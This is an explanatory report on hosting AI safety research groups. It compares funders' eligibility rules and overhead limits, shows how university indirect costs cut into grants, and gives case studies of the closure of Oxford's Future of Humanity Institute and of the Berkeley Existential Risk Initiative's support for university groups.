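Credibility with governments is probably the hardest benefit for a small charity to copy. The Berkeley Risk and Security Lab's faculty directors included Janet Napolitano, a former US Secretary of Homeland Security who had run the University of California system, and Michael Nacht, a former assistant secretary of defence. Researchers connected with the lab had already worked with the State Department on AI in nuclear command and with the United Nations on military AI. Founders Pledge also expected the lab to criticise government programmes when necessary, and thought research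 centres that depend on government funding would find this harder.

Founders Pledge placed one of its researchers on the lab's external advisory board to help keep the lab true to its mission. An advisory board lacks a university's legal authority, so Founders Pledge could object if the lab drifted from that mission but could not stop it.

Access to computing is less of a reason to choose a university than it used to be. Many universities have shared clusters, but AI safety funders now offer computing directly. *The Alignment Project*, from the UK AI Security Institute, describes a fund that offers successful applicants cloud computing and credits for using AI models, whether or not they work at a university.

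### Which funders require a host

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI and funds research on making it safe, launched the Alignment Project in July 2025. The fund's backers include the British, Canadian and Australian governments, AI companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic, and philanthropic funders. In its first round it awarded more than £27 million to over 60 projects. Much of this money came from outside the EA community, and nonprofits and companies could apply as well as universities.

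According to the UK AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025), lead applicants to the Alignment Project fund had to have an employment contract with the host organisation for the whole grant. PhD students usually couldn't lead a project, because most universities don't employ them. The fund accepted independent researchers, but would usually pair them with an organisation to receive and manage the grant. It wouldn't pay to set up a new legal entity.

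Schmidt Sciences, which paid for part of Epoch's FrontierMath, offered grants of two sizes in 2026, up to $1 million and from $1 million to more than $5 million. Its *Science of Trustworthy AI Program Frequently Asked Questions* (2026) requires the recipient to have 501(c)(3) status or a foreign equivalent by the final stage of selection. Universities and ordinary nonprofits both qualify. Our three researchers could presumably apply through a fiscal sponsor, but a company couldn't lead a project.

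The Cooperative AI Foundation, which supports research on how AI systems interact with each other and with people, invited individual researchers as well as institutions to apply by 8 August 2026. Its call, *Scaling AI Safety for a Multi-Agent World*, applies Schmidt Sciences' limit on indirect costs to any project Schmidt Sciences funds.

Coefficient Giving limits universities' indirect costs to 10 per cent of direct costs, according to its *Policy on Indirect Costs*. Its *Public Frequently Asked Questions* calls this limit "non-negotiable" and says the limit for other organisations is typically 15 per cent.

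| Funder | Does an applicant need a university? | Indirect costs it will pay |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment Project, 2025 | No, but the lead applicant needs an employer or a host to manage the grant | 20% of labour costs, or an amount the host calculates and justifies |
| Schmidt Sciences, 2026 | No, a 501(c)(3) charity or foreign equivalent also qualifies | Up to 10% of the whole award |
| Cooperative AI Foundation, 2026 | No, individuals may apply | Up to 10% if Schmidt Sciences pays |
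| Coefficient Giving | No | Up to 10% of direct costs for universities, typically 15% for others |

In all four cases, a team outside a university could get money. A university host is most useful for the large academic grants that these programmes don't offer, such as the Leverhulme Trust's, and for applicants whose credibility depends on working with a professor.

University affiliation also helps with cash flow. The Alignment Project normally pays monthly in arrears, after the recipient reports its progress, so a team spending £25,000 a month would have to find at least the first £25,000 itself. A university can easily cover that, and so can a sponsor with reserves.

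### Leading a grant and getting it approved

Universities restrict who may lead a grant, because the leader is responsible for the research and the spending. At UC Santa Barbara, another University of California campus, those eligible under *PI Eligibility* include people who work at least half-time as professional researchers or adjunct professors. Anyone named as a leader must hold an eligible post or obtain an exception. A professor who led the grant on our three researchers' behalf would have formal authority over their project.

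The Alignment Project set a fast timetable for its first funding round. According to *How to apply*, from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), applications opened on 30 July 2025 and closed on 10 September. Shortlisted applicants had until 15 October to write a full proposal with help from an AISI researcher. AISI planned to decide between 5 and 19 November, eight to ten weeks after the first deadline, and to hold the opening meeting within two weeks of signing the agreement.

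Universities often struggle to meet such a timetable. Their research offices commonly ask for a finished proposal about a week before the deadline to check the budget. After an award, they may take weeks or months to negotiate the terms and create an account. AISI let applicants submit a first outline before they had all their approvals, but it gave them only a week to sign the agreement and generally refused to negotiate its terms.

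Recruitment takes even longer. One applicant asked AISI how a project could start within two weeks if the university first had to hire someone, and AISI replied that the proposed timetable could include time for recruitment. A university can start immediately if it already employs the right postdoctoral researcher, but it may need several months if it must advertise the post. Sponsors such as Rethink Priorities exist partly to hire people more quickly. Some groups avoid university delays by working with the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, the charity that once sponsored MATS.

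Schmidt Sciences usually funds a project through a series of one-year gifts or grants, and it doesn't promise the later ones. A university that needs several years' funding before it can offer someone a post may therefore be unable to hire. Schmidt Sciences will sometimes pay more in advance if the university proves that its rules or the law require it. Schmidt Sciences must also confirm that a foreign university is equivalent to a US charity, which can take up to 90 days if nobody has checked before.

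Moving a grant between universities may be impossible. The Alignment Project's agreement is with the university, so it ends if the lead researcher takes a job elsewhere. A researcher who joins a university to win such a grant can therefore expect to stay until the project is finished.

### How much of a grant reaches the research

A university usually calculates its indirect costs as a percentage of a project's direct costs, which are the expenses it can assign to that project alone, such as a researcher's salary or a conference ticket.

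If an award of size A has to cover both research and indirect costs, and the university charges indirect costs at rate r on all direct costs, A/(1 + r) is left for research. At a rate of 60 per cent, each $1.00 of research needs $1.60 from the funder, so a $1 million award pays for $625,000 of research. The university receives the other $375,000, which is 37.5 per cent of the award, not the 60 per cent that people often assume from the rate.

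| Rate on direct costs | Left for research from $1 million | Indirect costs |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | $909,000 | $91,000 |
| 15% | $870,000 | $130,000 |
| 40% | $714,000 | $286,000 |
| 60% | $625,000 | $375,000 |
| 60.5% | $623,000 | $377,000 |

The amount left for research depends on what a funder applies its overhead rate to. Schmidt Sciences calculates its 10 per cent from the whole award, so a university may take $100,000 of a $1 million grant. That leaves $900,000 for research, about $9,000 less than under Coefficient Giving's rule. The Alignment Project's simplest option adds 20 per cent to labour costs only. If salaries made up 70 per cent of a project's direct costs, the overall rate would be 14 per cent, and about £877,000 of a £1 million grant would be left for research.

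Berkeley's overhead rate for research on campus is 60.5 per cent. It was 50.4 per cent in the early 2000s, according to the University of California's *UC Facilities and Administrative (F&A, Indirect) Cost Rates* (2025). The university negotiates the rate with the US Department of Health and Human Services, and the existing rate applies provisionally if an agreement expires before the next one is ready. Other sponsored activities have a lower rate of 40 per cent, according to *Contracts & Grants*, a guide from the Lawrence Hall of Science, Berkeley's public science centre. A project that mainly runs public events might qualify for that rate. Some universities also charge much less for work off campus. The University of Oregon, for example, charges 49 per cent on campus and 26 per cent off it.

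A university doesn't charge the full overhead rate on every expense. UC Santa Cruz's *Policies and Procedures Impacting Sponsored Projects* explains the usual method, called modified total direct costs, which applies the rate to salaries, supplies, travel and services. The rate doesn't apply to equipment, rent, student tuition, scholarships, support payments to programme participants, or anything above the first $25,000 of each subgrant to another institution.

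Suppose Berkeley receives $1 million for a project that spends $120,000 on computer servers and $80,000 on tuition. Both expenses are exempt from overhead, so the remaining $800,000 has to cover the other research costs and the 60.5 per cent charge on them. That leaves about $498,000 for those costs and $302,000 for overhead. Including the servers and tuition, the project has about $698,000 to spend on research, or $75,000 more than if the charge applied to every expense.

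Indirect costs can depend on whether AI researchers buy computing equipment or rent it. If the project spent the same $120,000 on cloud computing and the university treated it as an ordinary service, the university would receive about $45,000 more in indirect costs. Some universities exempt cloud computing from these costs, so a team should ask before deciding whether to buy or rent.

### Who pays when a foundation sets a low limit

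The University of California applies its negotiated formulas to outside funders in general, not only to federal agencies, according to its *Background on Rate Agreements*. But universities often accept a lower rate from a foundation with a published limit, because refusing would mean losing the whole grant. With such a limit, a university can cost about as much as a fiscal sponsor. Under Coefficient Giving's 10 per cent limit, our three researchers could spend about $273,000 of their $300,000 on research. That is within the range that Ashgro's fees would leave them, and about $15,000 more than they would have at Rethink Priorities' usual starting rate.

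If the same $300,000 had to cover Berkeley's full rate, only $187,000 would be left. A government grant that pays the full rate therefore gives researchers much less than its total suggests, unless the agency adds the indirect costs to the research budget they requested.

A foundation's limit on indirect costs doesn't reduce the university's actual expenses. On a $1 million grant with a 10 per cent limit, Berkeley would receive about $91,000 in indirect costs. If every expense were subject to its normal rate, it would charge $550,000 for the same research. The university has to cover the $459,000 difference from other income or spend less on shared services. If the limit applied to all of CHAI's 2021 grant, it left about $10.9 million for research, compared with $7.4 million at Berkeley's present full rate.

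These calculations probably overstate what an AI safety group costs its host. The negotiated rate is an average that includes chemistry and biology laboratories, which are expensive to run, while someone proving theorems about AI mainly needs a desk and an internet connection. Still, 10 per cent may not pay even for that person's office and the staff who manage the grant. Research administrators argue in SRAI's *Hot Issues in Federal Grants Management* (2026) that universities already subsidise much of the indirect cost of federal research, even though federal grants pay far higher rates.

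Some universities have begun to make researchers cover the shortfall. Under a trial that started in November 2025, Harvard's Faculty of Arts and Sciences and its engineering school require foundations and nonprofits to pay at least 15 per cent overhead on everything except major equipment. If a funder's limit is lower, Harvard FAS's *Indirect Costs* says the grant can be accepted only if the shortfall is recovered in another way, such as by charging the grant for part of a professor's salary during the academic year.

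Under Coefficient Giving's limit, the gap on a $1 million grant would be about $45,000. If that much of the grant went to salary that Harvard would otherwise have paid, the researchers would lose nearly all the benefit of the lower limit.

Coefficient Giving also forbids the main recipient from charging indirect costs on money it passes to other institutions. This prevents two universities from both charging for the same work, but the lead university gets nothing for checking its partners' spending, which makes a large collaboration less attractive to the office that must administer it than to a researcher.

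Low limits on overhead help donors pay for more research, but they may also make a department less willing to give a group more space or defend it in a dispute. The department may accept the cost if it values the group's students, publications and reputation enough. Even so, a centre whose grants don't cover its share of the bills depends on the university's goodwill. Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute lost that goodwill before its faculty froze the institute's hiring and fundraising.

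### Federal pressure on universities since 2025

On 7 February 2025 the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) announced that it would cap its payments to universities for indirect costs, or overhead, at 15 per cent on new and existing grants. NIH spent more than $35 billion on competitive grants in the 2023 financial year, of which about $9 billion went to overhead (NIH 2025). On $1 million of ordinary research costs, a university with Berkeley's rate would have received $150,000 for overhead instead of $605,000.

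The Department of Energy announced its own 15 per cent limit on 11 April, according to Granted AI (2026), a company that sells grant-writing tools. The NSF followed in May, and the Defense Department also adopted one. The NSF matters most to AI safety because it pays for much of the computer science research at American universities.

Universities successfully challenged the limits in court. A federal judge permanently blocked the NIH's policy in April 2025, and an appeals court upheld that decision in January 2026. Thirteen universities and three higher education associations sued the NSF the day after it announced its limit. A judge struck down that limit seven weeks later, and Congress blocked it again in its spending law for the 2026 financial year (Granted AI, 2026).

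The administration's budget proposal of 3 April 2026 again included a 15 per cent limit for the NIH, which Congress would have to approve. But federal officials were still signing agreements at much higher rates that summer. The University of Oregon's *Colleges and Universities Rate Agreement* (2026), dated 27 July, keeps the university's 49 per cent rate until June 2027.

University associations have proposed two models to replace the present system of overhead payments. According to Science's *U.S. academics call for reforms in research overhead payments* (2025), both would give universities a chance to recover all the costs they believe they are owed, including some that current rates exclude. The associations also want to cut the cost of complying with federal rules. If they succeeded, a university might charge some grants more than it does now, but explain more clearly what the money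 paid for.

The administration has also withheld grants from particular universities. In April 2025 it froze more than $2 billion of Harvard's federal funding in a dispute over campus antisemitism and how the university was run. A federal judge ruled the freeze unlawful that September. Agencies suspended hundreds of millions of dollars in grants to the University of California, Los Angeles, before a court ordered them to restore much of the money.

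These freezes affected researchers who had no part in the disputes, much as FTX's bankruptcy affected projects at Effective Ventures that had never received FTX money. The damage to an AI safety group would depend on who paid its staff. CHAI's largest grants came from a private foundation, so a freeze at Berkeley wouldn't have stopped them. A doctoral student paid from a professor's NSF grant would not have been protected, even if they shared an office with someone paid from the foundation's grants.

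A permanent federal limit on overhead would also affect privately funded groups. Berkeley can accept 10 per cent overhead from a foundation partly because it has other income to pay for its buildings and administrators. If federal agencies paid only 15 per cent, Berkeley would have less money to cover the shortfall and might follow Harvard in asking researchers to cover it from their grants.

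## The Future of Humanity Institute: an Oxford faculty's freeze on hiring and fundraising

The Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) was a research group at Oxford University that studied dangers to humanity's survival. It employed some of the first academics to work on AI safety. FHI belonged to the Faculty of Philosophy, although most of its later staff were not philosophers. In 2020 the faculty froze FHI's hiring and fundraising. Oxford closed FHI on 16 April 2024, with a large part of its biggest grant still unspent.

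Most of what the public knows about the dispute comes from FHI's side. The fullest insider account is Anders Sandberg's *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024* (2024), which he warned was neither unbiased nor complete. The journalist Tom Ough's *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute* is based mainly on interviews with former staff. Oxford answered his detailed questions with a three-sentence statement.

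### The donors Oxford helped to find

The philosopher Nick Bostrom founded FHI in 2005 with about three years of funding from James Martin, an IT entrepreneur who had just given Oxford more than £70 million, then the largest donation in the university's history. Bostrom already knew of Martin, and another Oxford philosopher told him that Martin wanted to pay for research on the future. Bostrom took his case to the university's development office, which raises money from donors. FHI's staff liked to say that Oxford then seated the two men together at a dinner, but Bostrom remembers no single turning point.

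Fiscal sponsors such as Convergence Analysis and Rethink Priorities leave fundraising to their projects, but Oxford had an office that looked for donors like Martin. He paid for a new interdisciplinary school at the university, which passed his money on to groups like FHI. The school also promoted FHI's work to policymakers and gave it an ally inside the university.

Sandberg lists FHI's main early funders:

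| Funder | Period | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| James Martin's school at Oxford | 2006 to 2012 | £1.3 million |
| The same school, for research on future technology | 2012 to 2014 | £1.2 million, plus £225,000 from a private donor |
| Amlin, a reinsurance company | 2013 to 2016 | £0.9 million |
| Other private donors | Before 2016 | £760,000 |
| Future of Life Institute, to FHI's researchers | 2015 | $1.8 million |

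The European Union paid for a project on the ethics of human enhancement from 2006 to 2008, and the European Research Council later awarded €2 million for work on decisions under extreme uncertainty. Much of this money had no connection with effective altruism, which didn't yet exist in 2005. FHI is therefore one of the best examples of a university bringing new donors to AI safety, although its early research covered many other subjects.

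Outside money came with conditions. FHI had only three paid researchers besides Bostrom in its first years, and Sandberg says they sometimes had to study less relevant topics to pay the bills. The insurer Amlin, for example, wanted to know whether insurers were exposing themselves to a shared risk by using the same catastrophe models. The work led to a scoring system in 2015, but the subject was never a natural fit for FHI, which handed it over to another Oxford institute.

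The need for academic funding may also have helped FHI get on with its host. Its few researchers published 40 journal papers between November 2005 and July 2007, a kind of work that a philosophy faculty knows how to value. The need for academic funding eased once FHI found a donor who shared its priorities.

### £13.3 million for a group in a philosophy faculty

Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, a bestseller about the dangers of AI that surpasses human abilities, made FHI famous in 2014. Open Philanthropy then became its most important funder. It recommended £1.6 million in March 2017, mainly for reserves and new staff, and a much larger series of awards in July 2018, which Oxford publicised as £13.3 million. According to Sandberg, the donation behind the 2018 awards was the largest in the faculty's history. The Oxford Martin School's announcement, *£13.3m boost for Oxford’s Future of Humanity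 Institute*, included the hope that the money would help talented new people enter the field.

The table uses the dollar amounts in Open Philanthropy's records.

| Date | Purpose | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| March 2017 | Reserves and new staff | $1,995,425 |
| July 2018 | Research on AI, biological risks and long-term strategy | $12,250,810 |
| February 2020 | Places for doctoral students | $939,263 |
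| 2020 | Research Scholars Programme, for people early in their careers | $1,586,224 |
| 2021 | More support for early-career researchers | $3,121,861 |
| No date given | A survey of economists | $30,000 |
| No date given | Administration, paid through Effective Ventures | $400,000 |

These grants total about $20.3 million. EA Forum's *Future of Humanity Institute* gives a consistent figure of more than $20 million by July 2022. It also lists nearly $250,000 from the Survival and Flourishing Fund. Once FHI's budget depended on these two funders, Oxford was no longer bringing it many donors from outside the EA community.

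The 2018 award may have been smaller than its headline figure. Open Philanthropy's *Future of Humanity Institute* describes awards of "up to" £13,428,434 over three years, then worth well over $17 million, but gives the amount as $12,250,810. Some of the money Sandberg calls unspent may therefore never have reached Oxford.

FHI grew to about 40 staff shortly before the pandemic, besides interns and visitors. Ough reports that by then it was larger than the philosophy faculty that housed it and employed many more non-philosophers than philosophers. The arrangement had made sense for four people writing about ethics, but it was much harder to justify for a group that included computer scientists, biologists and people who had modelled risk in a reinsurance project, because the faculty's administrators had to process all their contracts.

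Spending the money would have required many more contracts. The full award came to nearly £4.5 million a year. If each researcher cost £70,000 a year including pension and taxes, the award would have paid for about 64 people, more than FHI ever had, even with its other grants.

### 308 emails

Because FHI was legally part of Oxford, every purchase or appointment needed the cooperation of people who didn't work for Bostrom, many of them in the faculty.

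One of FHI's administrators counted 308 emails that staff had to read and write to get a small grant into FHI's account at the faculty, after both the funder and the university had approved it. The staff jokingly named this amount of work "the Oxford". At three minutes an email, that is more than 15 hours, or about two working days. One example can't show how long most grants took, but it does show that a lot of work may remain after a university approves a grant before the money can be spent.

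Hiring caused more serious trouble. Sandberg says that FHI found it nearly impossible to appoint senior people whose subject belonged to another faculty. The faculty also expected candidates to have conventional academic careers, which made it hard to hire anyone else and, he adds, sometimes kept FHI from hiring people from under-represented groups. Oxford's pay scales applied regardless of how much money a donor had. Bostrom told Ough about a Yale law graduate who started as an unpaid intern refilling the paper in the office machines and later became a poorly paid administrator.

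These procedures were too slow for some urgent work in 2020. Jan Kulveit, an FHI researcher, had led a project that forecast the first wave of Covid-19, and he wanted to extend it to the whole world and warn of a second wave. He had an offer of philanthropic money, but the plan involved paying outside software engineers, and Oxford's rules made the grant so difficult to accept that the expansion never happened.

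FHI's operations staff made up for some of this by working extremely long hours. Tanya Singh, who held several senior operations roles there, sometimes worked 22 hours in a day. Bostrom has praised such efforts as heroic. They also hid how fragile the arrangement was, since it depended on people working through the night and would stop functioning when they left.

### How a hiring freeze emptied the institute

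In its closing statement, the Future of Humanity Institute says that the faculty froze hiring and fundraising "starting in 2020". Ough dates the hiring freeze to late 2020 and attributes it to the university. Many universities restricted hiring that year because of the pandemic, so the freeze could have begun as an ordinary precaution. But that would not explain why it lasted for years, or why it covered fundraising by a group with millions of pounds available.

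Ough says that FHI occasionally negotiated exceptions to the hiring freeze. Good Ventures records the $3,121,861 grant for early-career researchers as going through the University of Oxford, and Open Philanthropy labels it 2021, after the freeze had begun. Oxford may have agreed to the grant earlier or allowed it as a special case.

Even with exceptions, the freeze hurt FHI more than it would have hurt most departments, because FHI had few permanent posts. It gave new researchers contracts of two or three years so that it could take chances on unusual people without employing them indefinitely. Sandberg estimates that about 30 per cent received an extension. If that rate had applied to all 40 staff at the institute's peak, only 12 would have remained after three years without hiring. The senior researchers stayed longer, so the real decline was slower, but the institute could shrink without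 dismissing anyone. Sandberg writes in *Thoughts at the End of an Era* (2024) that the short contracts "really bit us once we could not hire".

By June 2022 FHI had no more staff than in 2017. Singh left that month, and the faculty lent the institute a part-time administrator who covered a fraction of her hours. FHI also lost the ability to update its website that year.

Our three researchers could be in the same position with their $300,000. If they moved to a university on one-year contracts and it declined to renew them, the unspent part of the grant would still be in the university's account, restricted to AI safety research, with no one employed to do it. The university wouldn't have misused the money or broken its promise to the donor. The donor could ask for the unspent money back, depending on the agreement, and the researchers would have to find another organization to receive it.

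Open Philanthropy had more influence than most donors, and FHI asked it to press Oxford's vice-chancellor to give the institute greater autonomy. FHI's staff told Ough that Oxford took this badly. Open Philanthropy sent the $400,000 for administration through Effective Ventures, bypassing the university. A charity outside Oxford could pay for help that the faculty was slow to supply, but it couldn't give anyone an Oxford contract.

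### Mistakes on FHI's side

In his report's section on the institute's failures, Sandberg writes that FHI didn't put enough effort into university politics or its relationship with the faculty. It made "serious missteps" in several messages to other parts of the university because it misjudged how their readers would take them. It also kept its informal structure for too long as it grew. In his later essay, he compares Oxford to a coral reef whose holes shelter strange fish, and FHI to a fish that outgrew its hole and had to either become exposed or enlarge the hole and upset its neighbours.

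Others who worked there are harsher. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, an FHI administrator before he ran CSER at Cambridge, wrote that in his time FHI "constantly incurred heavy costs for being uncooperative". He left long before the freeze, so the trouble predates any decision made in 2020. Some of the faculty's complaints were small, such as staff using Gmail instead of Outlook and travelling without risk assessments. FHI also once forgot to cancel a SIM card it had bought for a visitor, and the faculty had to pay the monthly charges.

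Small lapses like these were a nuisance to the faculty employee who had to correct them. FHI's managers saw the rules as obstacles to urgent research, but a university administrator could reasonably have seen FHI as a group that brought in millions of pounds and left others to answer for its paperwork.

The most detailed criticism came from Owen Cotton-Barratt, who had created the Research Scholars Programme. When he resigned in August 2021, he wrote a letter in which he praised Bostrom's intellectual leadership but said that Bostrom delegated badly and put his own research ahead of FHI's relationship with Oxford. Cotton-Barratt shared the letter with colleagues and some of FHI's allies, and someone else passed it to the faculty. Bostrom thought the letter was well meant, but he told Ough that it set back FHI's dealings with the administration by about a year.

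*The Misfit Prodigy* (Ough, 2025), a book chapter that repeats much of Ough's article, adds criticism from Carla Cremer, a former research scholar. She said that Bostrom's autocratic leadership overrode signs that things were going wrong, and that stubbornness may suit a philosopher better than the head of an institute in a political setting. Some of his staff foresaw the danger in 2019, when they listed threats to FHI's existence in a shared document and many suggested administrative trouble, including a hiring freeze.

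FHI and the faculty also had different priorities in research and hiring. Niel Bowerman, FHI's assistant director from 2015 to 2017, said the faculty valued well-cited papers in prestigious journals, while FHI valued "cool ideas that could improve the world". Bostrom thought the faculty expected to appoint someone to teach ancient philosophy and replace them 40 years later, while FHI wanted to change subjects whenever a more important one appeared.

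Better manners might not have removed that difference, but the Global Priorities Institute suggests that the faculty could tolerate an institute like FHI. It belonged to the same faculty, also studied large questions about the future and had close ties to effective altruism. It was still open when Ough wrote in November 2024, and he describes it as less eccentric than FHI and easier for other academics to understand. The centres at Cambridge and Berkeley also kept their hosts' support. FHI's subject alone therefore can't explain what happened to it.

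### The controversy over Bostrom's old email

In January 2023 Bostrom published an apology for an email he had sent in 1996, when he was 23, to an online group interested in using technology to transform human life. Émile P. Torres, a critic of the movement's ideas, had found the email, and Bostrom expected it to be published. In a discussion about blunt language, he had written that he believed black people were less intelligent than white people. He had also used a racist slur to describe how he expected others to hear the remark.

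Bostrom called the email disgusting and said he completely repudiated it. In his apology, he described unequal access to education, nutrition and health care as deeply unfair, and said that whether groups differ genetically in cognitive ability was outside his expertise. Critics objected especially to that last statement because it left open a claim they expected him to reject. Some FHI staff also disapproved of the apology.

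Oxford suspended Bostrom while it investigated, and barred him from contacting colleagues or doing any work for FHI. In August 2023 the university told him that it did not consider him a racist and considered his apology sincere. He then returned to his duties.

The suspension weakened an institute that had already lost most of its staff. According to Ough's sources, Oxford refused to discuss FHI's future with anyone but its director, whom the university had barred from discussing the subject. Members had also spent much of the previous summer travelling to the Bahamas, where Sam Bankman-Fried was planning large donations. The collapse of his exchange, FTX, had embarrassed everyone associated with those donations.

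The email can't have caused the freeze, which began more than two years before the email became public. It could have influenced the closure, because the faculty decided not to renew the remaining contracts only a few months after the investigation ended. The Center for Genetics and Society's *End of the Future of Humanity* argues that Oxford wanted to distance itself from the ideas behind the email. Bostrom says the university told him, when he asked, that the email had nothing to do with the closure, and Oxford has not contradicted him.

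### Rescue plans and the closure

FHI's senior staff considered several ways to save it. Bostrom could have remained head of research and handed management to a chief executive, which would have addressed much of Cotton-Barratt's criticism. The institute could have joined one of Oxford's colleges, which are separate legal bodies with their own money, or left the university. It also held talks with the Faculty of Physics about moving there. Some staff suspected the philosophy faculty of blocking that move, but Ough reports no evidence beyond their suspicion.

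Staff were reluctant to leave Oxford because the connection had given FHI standing with governments and the press when few people took its subjects seriously, and had brought in doctoral students from almost every part of the university. By the time its founders might have been willing to give up the Oxford name, they had fewer people and less momentum to take with them. Bostrom now wishes he had closed FHI himself in 2019 or 2020.

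In late 2023 the faculty announced that it wouldn't renew the remaining contracts. One researcher, Lewis Hammond, learned of the closure in March 2024 from a university IT worker who told him he would have to return his computer. On 16 April the institute replaced its website with a short notice.

### What the faculty has never explained

Oxford said in a statement that it decided to close FHI after considering the best structures for its research, as it regularly does, and that FHI had made an important contribution to a new field. Bostrom says the university told him privately that it lacked the "operational bandwidth" to manage the institute.

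The faculty has never publicly explained why it froze FHI's hiring and fundraising, what the institute would have had to do to end the freeze, why the dispute lasted more than three years without a settlement, or what became of the unspent money. The head of the faculty during much of this period declined to comment to Ough. Former staff say relations began to decline when that person's term started in 2018, but FHI also won its largest grant and began two new training programmes that year, so the faculty's workload was rising anyway.

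A shortage of administrators is a plausible reason for the freeze. Even Sandberg attributes the unspent grant partly to the faculty's "limited" capacity for hiring, and a faculty that can't manage its existing grants has good cause to refuse new ones. Low overhead rates may have made the shortage worse. If the 10 per cent limit that Coefficient Giving now sets for universities had applied in 2018, Oxford would have received at most about £1.2 million in indirect costs from an award of £13.4 million, or some £400,000 a year. That would pay for several administrators, but universities keep much of this income for central services and buildings, so the faculty might have received little of it.

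The weakness of this explanation is that Open Philanthropy was willing to pay for administration directly, as its $400,000 grant shows. A faculty that wanted to keep FHI could have asked for more such money to hire staff. The former employees who spoke to Ough all believed that the freeze and related measures were meant to hold the institute back. They may be right, but they were guessing at the motives of people who haven't told their side. Within four months of the closure, Oxford announced a new laboratory for human-centred AI in the same faculty, so it evidently hadn't lost interest in the subject.

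### The Centre for the Governance of AI leaves first

Allan Dafoe joined FHI in 2017 to start a programme on the governance of AI, which studies the laws, institutions and agreements that could make AI development safer. The programme became FHI's largest team. In 2021 it left Oxford as the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI). Sandberg says it left to escape the restrictions that the faculty's administration had imposed.

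Effective Ventures sponsored GovAI until 15 November 2024, so for more than three years GovAI could employ people and accept grants without depending on the faculty or setting up its own charity. Its fellowship programme kept growing during that time, despite Effective Ventures' crisis after FTX's bankruptcy.

GovAI began in the same institute and under the same faculty, so it is the closest, though imperfect, test of what FHI could have gained by leaving. GovAI had a single subject that governments were beginning to care about, while FHI's researchers also worked on alien civilisations and the ethics of digital minds, which had fewer donors. GovAI also left early, with its team largely intact and a sponsor ready to take it.

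GovAI gave up an Oxford address and easy access to doctoral students, but not necessarily the field's main sources of money, because the funders most interested in AI safety, including Open Philanthropy, made grants to charities as readily as to universities. Oxford's name and Martin's donation had been worth much more to FHI in 2005, when it had no record and most academics found its subject strange, than they were to GovAI 16 years later.

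After 2024, several FHI researchers continued their work outside the university. By 2025, Toby Ord, a senior staff member who had stayed until the end, and Fin Moorhouse, a younger researcher, had joined Forethought. Forethought, a former Effective Ventures project, is in Oxford but isn't affiliated with the university.

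## The Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative: a charity working beside university groups

In 2020 a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) was offered money to pay outside software engineers, but the university's rules made it too difficult to accept. The Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative (BERI), a US public charity, deals with this kind of problem. Researchers keep their university posts, and BERI buys equipment, hires contractors and pays for travel when the university would do so slowly or not at all.

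BERI has worked with groups at Berkeley, Oxford, Cambridge, Stanford, MIT and elsewhere. When it invited applications in July 2023, BERI said its help commonly included buying equipment, software and food, providing an Uber account for travel, and hiring experts to support research. Both groups and individual academics could apply.

### Hiring an engineer by each route

Suppose our three researchers now work at a university, which holds their $300,000 grant, and they need a software engineer for three months at a cost of $30,000. If they use the grant, the university must first decide whether the engineer is an employee or a contractor. An employee needs a job description, a pay grade and usually an advertisement. A contractor typically has to register as a supplier, show proof of insurance and accept the university's standard contract, and the researchers may have to explain why they didn't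 get competing quotes. The engineer can start once the purchasing office issues an order. The university also charges indirect costs, which would be $3,000 at the 10 per cent Coefficient Giving allows and $18,150 at Berkeley's full rate.

If BERI has money for the group, one of the researchers writes to the group's contact at BERI. BERI checks that the work serves its charitable purpose and fits the budget, signs a contract with the engineer and pays the invoices. The university handles none of this administration and charges nothing. For a simple contract, this could take days instead of weeks.

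BERI also has paperwork to do for each grant. According to Siviq's *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative*, a profile based on the charity's 2023 tax return, BERI signs an agreement before it pays any grant, checks foreign individuals against the US sanctions list, and reviews a report on how the recipient used the money. But because BERI has only a few staff and one purpose, it can decide quickly whether an AI safety group needs an engineer.

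If the group wanted a computer instead, BERI might still own it. At the end of 2023, BERI had equipment that had cost $716,504, far more than its small core staff could need, so it probably owned machines that university groups used, or that MATS used while BERI was its sponsor.

The main difficulty is that the university already has the $300,000 and can't simply hand $30,000 of it to BERI. It would have to make BERI a supplier or give it a subgrant, and the researchers would have to go through the purchasing office again. They need a separate donation to BERI, and the best time to ask their funder for one is before the university signs for the whole grant.

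### From grantmaker to university helper

Andrew Critch, an AI safety researcher, founded BERI in 2017. It received one grant of $14,838 that year, but others were much larger. Open Philanthropy's *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative* records a grant of $403,890 in July 2017 for BERI's core costs and its work with CHAI, the AI safety centre at Berkeley. BERI's total revenue that year was $8.28 million, most of it probably from Jaan Tallinn.

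In its early years BERI also used Tallinn's donations to make grants to other charities. It later announced that it would hand this work over to others. In 2019 it granted about $2 million of Tallinn's money to start the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which supports many of Ashgro's projects.

| Year | Revenue | Spending |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | $8.28 million | $0.67 million |
| 2018 | $1.67 million | $3.84 million |
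| 2019 | $0.86 million | $3.51 million |
| 2020 | $1.95 million | $2.80 million |
| 2021 | $2.80 million | $2.45 million |
| 2022 | $6.86 million | $3.43 million |
| 2023 | $7.27 million | $6.95 million |
| 2024 | $5.76 million | $7.57 million |

Sawyer Bernath has run BERI since 2020. BERI had provided more than $4 million of administrative and operational support to university groups by 2022, and more than $6 million by July 2023. It had 14 university collaborations in January 2022. Two years later, according to BERI (2024), it was working with 37 groups and its full-time core staff had grown from one person to two. Its tax return lists 30 employees for 2023, because BERI also employed people who worked for MATS or on particular research projects.

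MATS accounts for much of the increase in spending. It cost BERI $3.72 million in 2023, more than half of the charity's total spending. The university collaborations cost $2.48 million, an average of about $67,000 for each of the 37 groups, but BERI didn't divide the money evenly. About $2.26 million went to its main programme, with groups at seven universities, and only $221,000 to a trial programme for smaller and more exploratory collaborations.

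BERI has sponsored other projects since MATS left. On its 2026 home page, it offers fiscal sponsorship alongside its university collaborations, with help on finance, staffing, grants and compliance. It claims more than 150 "groups and projects supported" (over 115 further down the page) and more than $33 million in programme spending since 2017. Only part of this support went to universities. BERI's total spending from 2017 to 2024 was $31.2 million, including MATS and the grants it made with Tallinn's money.

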